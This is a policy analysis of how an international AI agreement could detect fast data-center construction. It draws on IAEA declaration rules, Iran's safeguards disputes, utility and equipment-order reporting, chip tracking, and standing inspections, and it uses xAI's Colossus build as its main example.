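One could object that a rule doesn't need to leave time for intervention. Speed limits work because drivers expect a fine, even though the police rarely stop a car before it breaks the limit. IAEA inspections are likewise meant partly to deter cheating through the risk of early detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks as possible responses to a serious violation, which would ideally deter so well that they were never used. On this view, finding a forbidden cluster a month after it finishes its work is good enough if the punishment is certain and severe.

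The objection is strong for companies in countries with working courts. Such a company has assets to seize, executives to prosecute and customers to lose, and a late penalty hurts it as much as an early one. But a penalty has to exceed the gain to deter a company, and xAI evidently judged the legal risk over its turbines preferable to delay.

The case for relying on punishment after the fact is much weaker for a government that expects the forbidden model to change the balance of power, because punishment can't take away a model that its owner can copy. A country that gains a military or economic advantage from the model may also become harder to punish. Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI would endanger everyone, including its builder, so the whole purpose of the treaty is to prevent it. They also concede that sanctions did not persuade North Korea to give up its nuclear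 weapons program after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Construction time affects which type of deterrence is available. When W is longer than R, a government knows that others can stop the project before it benefits, so it has little reason to start. When W is shorter, others can only threaten to punish it later. That threat has to be larger, and the government has to believe that rivals would carry it out even though the model already exists and the punishment would hurt them too. Most governments could expect to be stopped during a 25-month build, but with a four-month build they would be weighing the gain against the threat of punishment.

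Deterrence also depends on the chance of detection. Fast construction reduces that chance as well as the warning time, because outsiders have only months to notice a project. But the project could still leak after construction, and a late leak is enough for a threat of punishment to work.

Late detection is more useful for rules that don't aim to prevent a model from existing, such as the many rules discussed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that cover how developers test a model and what safeguards they add before releasing it widely. If most of the harm would come from wide release, the period between the end of training and the release adds to the warning time. An inspector who learned of a secret training run a month after it ended could still demand tests before the public or an army began to use the model. The inspector would be too late if the danger came from what the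 developer did with the model inside its own data center.

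## Earlier signs than construction: declarations, equipment orders and chips

If outsiders notice a converted factory only when its chips are about to run, the warning has to come from something that happens before the work begins. Every builder decides to build, signs contracts, orders machinery and obtains chips. Requiring builders to report any of these steps could provide the first sign before groundwork starts, which would make s negative in the warning window formula.

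### A duty to declare

The IAEA also had too little warning of new nuclear plants, so it changed its reporting rule. Countries that accept full inspections sign a general agreement and a technical annex, the Subsidiary Arrangements. Code 3.1 of the annex sets the deadline for reporting a new plant. In the 1976 version, the deadline was normally 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (Acton, 2009) explains that this left inspectors too little time to plan and prepare. In the early 1990s, the agency began requiring countries to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it.

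Under the modified code, a government sends preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or to authorize one, according to the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017). It sends a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts. It sends another, describing the plant as built, by the old deadline of at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

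The table applies each deadline to Colossus, with AI chips in place of nuclear material. It assumes that work began on May 1, 2024, that the first rack arrived on July 3, and that xAI chose the building between Phoenix's announcement of the purchase and the first road work.

| Deadline | Latest date for Colossus | Days before September 2, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | December 27, 2023 to April 24, 2024 | 131 to 250 |
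| 180 days before construction | November 3, 2023 | 304 |
| 180 days before the first chips | January 5, 2024 | 241 |
| Actual public announcement | June 5, 2024 | 89 |

Any of the three would have given more notice than the public got. But the old 180-day deadline would probably have come earlier than the new one, which is tied to the decision to build, because xAI may have gone from choosing a building to installing racks in less than 180 days. A nuclear plant takes years to build, so the decision comes long before the last 180 days. An AI rule that copied only the modern "decision to build" deadline could therefore give less warning of a fast build than the 180-day deadline, which the IAEA found inadequate.

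On its actual schedule, xAI could not have declared the project 180 days before construction, because that deadline fell before Phoenix had announced that it had bought the factory. The rule would force a fast builder to wait. If xAI had decided on March 1, 2024 and declared the project that day, it could have started work on August 28 and finished the same 122-day conversion at the end of December. Other governments would have had ten months' notice before the chips ran, but the wait would also delay every builder with nothing to hide.

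The decision to build a data center is hard to date from outside. Even for Colossus, a well-documented project, the possible dates span four months. A rule could use a lease, a purchase or an equipment order as its trigger, since each leaves a dated document. It would also have to cover the decision to install chips in an existing building, or a company converting one could argue that it had constructed nothing.

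#### Iran's dispute over the deadline

Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 it announced a return to the old version. In September 2009 it reported a second enrichment plant, near Qom, which the United States said Iran had started building before 2007. Iran called the plant legal because its parliament had never ratified the modified code. Acton answers that the parliament had never ratified the original annex either, and that Iran regularly agreed to other changes in the annex without a vote. Nine days after the report, the IAEA's director general confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations.

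Iran again stopped applying the modified code in February 2021. According to a statement carried by the state news agency IRNA (2024), the code was a voluntary measure under the 2015 nuclear deal, and Iran could drop it after the United States withdrew from the deal. The IAEA's director general replies in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Iran accepted the code in 2003, before the deal, and that neither side can change the annex alone. Iran says that the old version applies and that it will provide information on new plants "in due time".

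The IAEA has the better legal argument, but it has received no early designs for the new reactors that Iran has publicly announced. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a full inspection agreement that does not apply the modified code.

A duty to declare sites helps even against a government that ignores it, because failing to declare is itself a violation. Inspectors at Qom did not have to show what Iran meant to do with the plant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation. If this allowed a firm judgment one month after work started instead of three, the window for the four-month build in the previous section would grow from two months to four. The gain would be largest if the duty applied to any site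 above a certain power, because inspectors could then act on evidence of turbines without proving that the building held AI chips.

### Land deals, permits and utility requests

American developers leave records before they break ground, including land contracts, permit applications and requests for power, but many try to keep these from the public. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, describes an NBC News review of more than 30 proposed data centers in 14 states. In most cases, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies, which conceal the real developer. A separate study found NDAs in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers. Hawkins (2026), in *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, reported the same practice in Louisiana.

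In Mason County, Kentucky, three men offered a farmer $10 million for his 250 acres in March 2025. One said he represented a "Fortune 100 company" but would not name it, and asked the farmer to sign an NDA. The farmer refused, but 18 of the 20 residents who received offers signed contracts. Five months later, officials first said at a public meeting that a developer was considering the county for a data center. A resident and NBC News asked for the records and were refused, because state law exempts documents about a company's possible location from disclosure until the company's interest is public.

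Records from the local power cooperative showed that a new customer wanted grid upgrades for a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031, but the project's owner was harder to find than its size. Utilities are the most useful source of such records because a developer can hide its name from them more easily than its power demand.

Secrecy about a data center project can last longer than a fast build takes. Residents of Farmington, Minnesota, learned only six months into the planning that a project was a data center, while xAI reported converting its Memphis factory in four months. Public records gave Memphis residents no warning before work started, because a property firm was the named buyer of the factory and xAI applied for its turbine permit only after the cluster was running.

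A government could give its regulator much of this information without making it public. A statute could require utilities and permit offices to confidentially report any project above a set size. Under many of the agreements that Kainz reviewed, officials are asked to limit disclosure only as far as freedom-of-information law permits, so the agreements are already subject to the law. Confidential reporting would also address the industry's main argument for secrecy, that competitors would learn its plans.

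Some projects could still go unreported. A site that runs entirely on its own generators need not ask a utility for power, and a builder who skips a permit leaves no application to report. Local records also give other countries little warning unless an agreement obliges governments to share them. A government building for itself could keep its records secret.

### Orders for power and cooling equipment

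Suppliers of turbines, transformers and cooling equipment often know about a project long before anyone can see it. SemiAnalysis counted more than 50 GW of firm equipment orders that had no construction site yet. A regulator with the power to demand order books could also get the buyers, delivery dates and destinations.

Treaty proposals have mostly overlooked orders for power and cooling equipment as an early sign of data center construction. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals into 34 types, and none is specifically about such orders. The closest is financial intelligence, which appears in two proposals.

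There are few enough suppliers to make a reporting requirement practical. The table lists the waiting times from earlier sections and the ways a fast builder could avoid them.

| Equipment | Who could report | Notice from an order | How a fast builder shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New piston engines | Makers such as Caterpillar and INNIO | 15–24 months | Buys from a failed project |
| New aircraft-derived turbines | Turbine makers | 18–36 months | Buys another customer's place in line |
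| Rented turbines and engines | Rental firms such as VoltaGrid | Weeks | Buys the rental firm |
| Large transformers | Transformer makers | About 2.5 years on average | Uses a site with a substation |
| Cooling and power modules | Makers such as Vertiv | Over 12 months | Rents cooling units |

For an ordinary project, these orders would give a year or more of notice. xAI avoided most of the waiting by renting, so for Colossus, rental firms would have had to report the orders. Those orders would have been hard to miss, since xAI reportedly leased a quarter of the country's mobile cooling capacity. But rented equipment can arrive within weeks, so quarterly reports would reach the regulator too late, and rental firms would have to report large contracts within days.

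The threshold would have to apply to a buyer's total purchases, including those of its affiliates. The missing 100 MW at Colossus in September 2024 could have come from seven 16 MW turbines, or from more than 300 fuel cells of 0.3 MW each. A rule covering only machines above 20 MW would have missed both.

Stockpiles like the one QTS keeps in Kansas make it harder to tell from an order which site the equipment is for, so a regulator would need reports of shipments out of storage as well as orders. If a builder buys its supplier, as Musk did with a mobile turbine company, it would be reporting its own orders.

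Inspectors also can't tell from orders what the equipment is for, because utilities, factories and hospitals buy the same machines. Some data center orders never lead to a data center. A report would therefore help inspectors decide where to look, but it wouldn't establish a violation. Internationally, reporting would work best against countries that import their equipment, since the supplier's government could demand the records. A country that makes its own turbines and chillers could keep its orders secret.

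### Following the chips

Every cluster needs chips, but it may not need a new building, a grid connection or a permit. Scher and Thiergart give three reasons to track chips instead of searching for data centers.

First, a government could hide the sites. Twenty data centers with 5,000 H100s each could train a model together, and even if this cost 30 percent more than using one site, a government could afford it. Each would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. That is too little to stand out when the world has roughly 500 data centers above 10 MW. A government could also power such sites without the public grid. The US Navy, for example, has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens of megawatts or more.

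Their second reason is that chips are closer to what the rule is meant to control. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of the power used by data centers went to work other than AI. Inspecting every large site would mean visiting many buildings with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks, and inspectors would still look for AI chips once inside.

The third is that few companies can make the chips. Scher and Thiergart put the number of factories needed for AI chips at fewer than 20. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. They propose tracking each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data center, with any transfer outside the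 system forbidden by default.

Scher and Thiergart would still monitor construction, and they think watching data centers may be enough for domestic rules, where the adversary is a company rather than a state.

#### How many chips outsiders can trace

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. These figures probably count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

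Most of that tracing was easy because five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The method is also much looser than tracking individual chips. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners using analysts' estimates, company statements and financial disclosures, and knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it.

Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller companies whose names are known. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has no definitive breakdown of these other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of their chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, though it would also be enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

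Colossus shows why the location of chips matters more than their ownership. Some of its chips had originally gone to Tesla, so a list of owners could have attributed them to a car company. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before any move, so xAI would have had to report the first rack by June 19, 2024, 75 days before Musk's date for the full cluster. That report would have given 104 days of warning in the previous section's example of a forbidden training run that ended around October 1, compared with 61 days from the lawyers' inquiry about turbines.

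Tracking sales of new chips could give similar notice. Epoch AI assumes about three months between a chip's sale and its first use, so a tracker who knew a chip's destination when it was sold would have roughly three months' warning, however quickly the data center was built.

#### Where tracking fails

Millions of chips are already in use. Scher and Thiergart propose that owners declare them and that inspectors then count them and install cameras to detect any removals. This needs no new technology, but it needs access to every site. Their alternative is for chips to report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply to work out the farthest away it could be. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Most chips already sold were not built for this, although a second processor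 installed beside them might do the job.

Smuggling can defeat both methods. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 12,500 servers, which would be hard to smuggle unnoticed in one shipment. Smaller thefts in transit are easier, and they matter more as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a forbidden model needs.

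Some makers may also stay outside the system. Huawei's chips could be tracked only if China let inspectors into the factories that make them. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor, which would also require the host government's cooperation. They consider a secret factory for leading chips infeasible today, but less so as violations come to require fewer and less advanced chips. Their analysis leaves out gaming chips. Scher and Thiergart worry that developers might one day pool those for training, but think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice.

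A break in monitoring is hard to repair. The IAEA lost access to Iran's workshops for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in February 2021. More than five years later, it could not say how many centrifuges Iran had. If inspectors lost access to a chip factory for a year, they would face the same uncertainty about the chips it made in that time.

### Inspection from the first day

A rule needs less advance warning if inspectors are present when the chips start running. Koopmanschap and Barten adopt the draft treaty's system of continuous monitoring, with standing access for inspectors. Inspectors would also rerun samples of the declared work to check that the results match. As a last resort, the operator could cut power to the whole site from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures would be technically sufficient, but they don't assess the legal, commercial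 or political obstacles.

Inspectors would also have to be ready as quickly as the builder. The IAEA found 180 days too short to prepare for one new plant, and a data center can now be built in less time. A rule could forbid anyone to switch on the chips until monitoring is in place. Each month of waiting would have cost xAI roughly $70 million for the first 139 MW at Colossus, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of how much value idle chips lose. A builder facing that loss would have good reason to declare early, so the rule would not need a compulsory six-month wait.

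Chip counts and camera monitoring could start soon. Violators could still get around the network sensors and built-in chip features until researchers solve several open problems, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It rates whistleblower programs and staff interviews as the options closest to ready. These can reveal a violation at any stage, including at an undeclared site, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

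Standing access lasts only as long as the host government allows it. In early June 2026 IAEA inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant, but the IAEA had no access to any of the country's other declared facilities during the period its report covers. One was an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

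An AI agreement could avoid this failure by barring chip suppliers from shipping to a new site until inspectors had seen the building and installed their equipment. A government that refused this first visit would get no chips. This would work for countries that import their chips, but a country that makes its own could refuse the visit and install its chips anyway.
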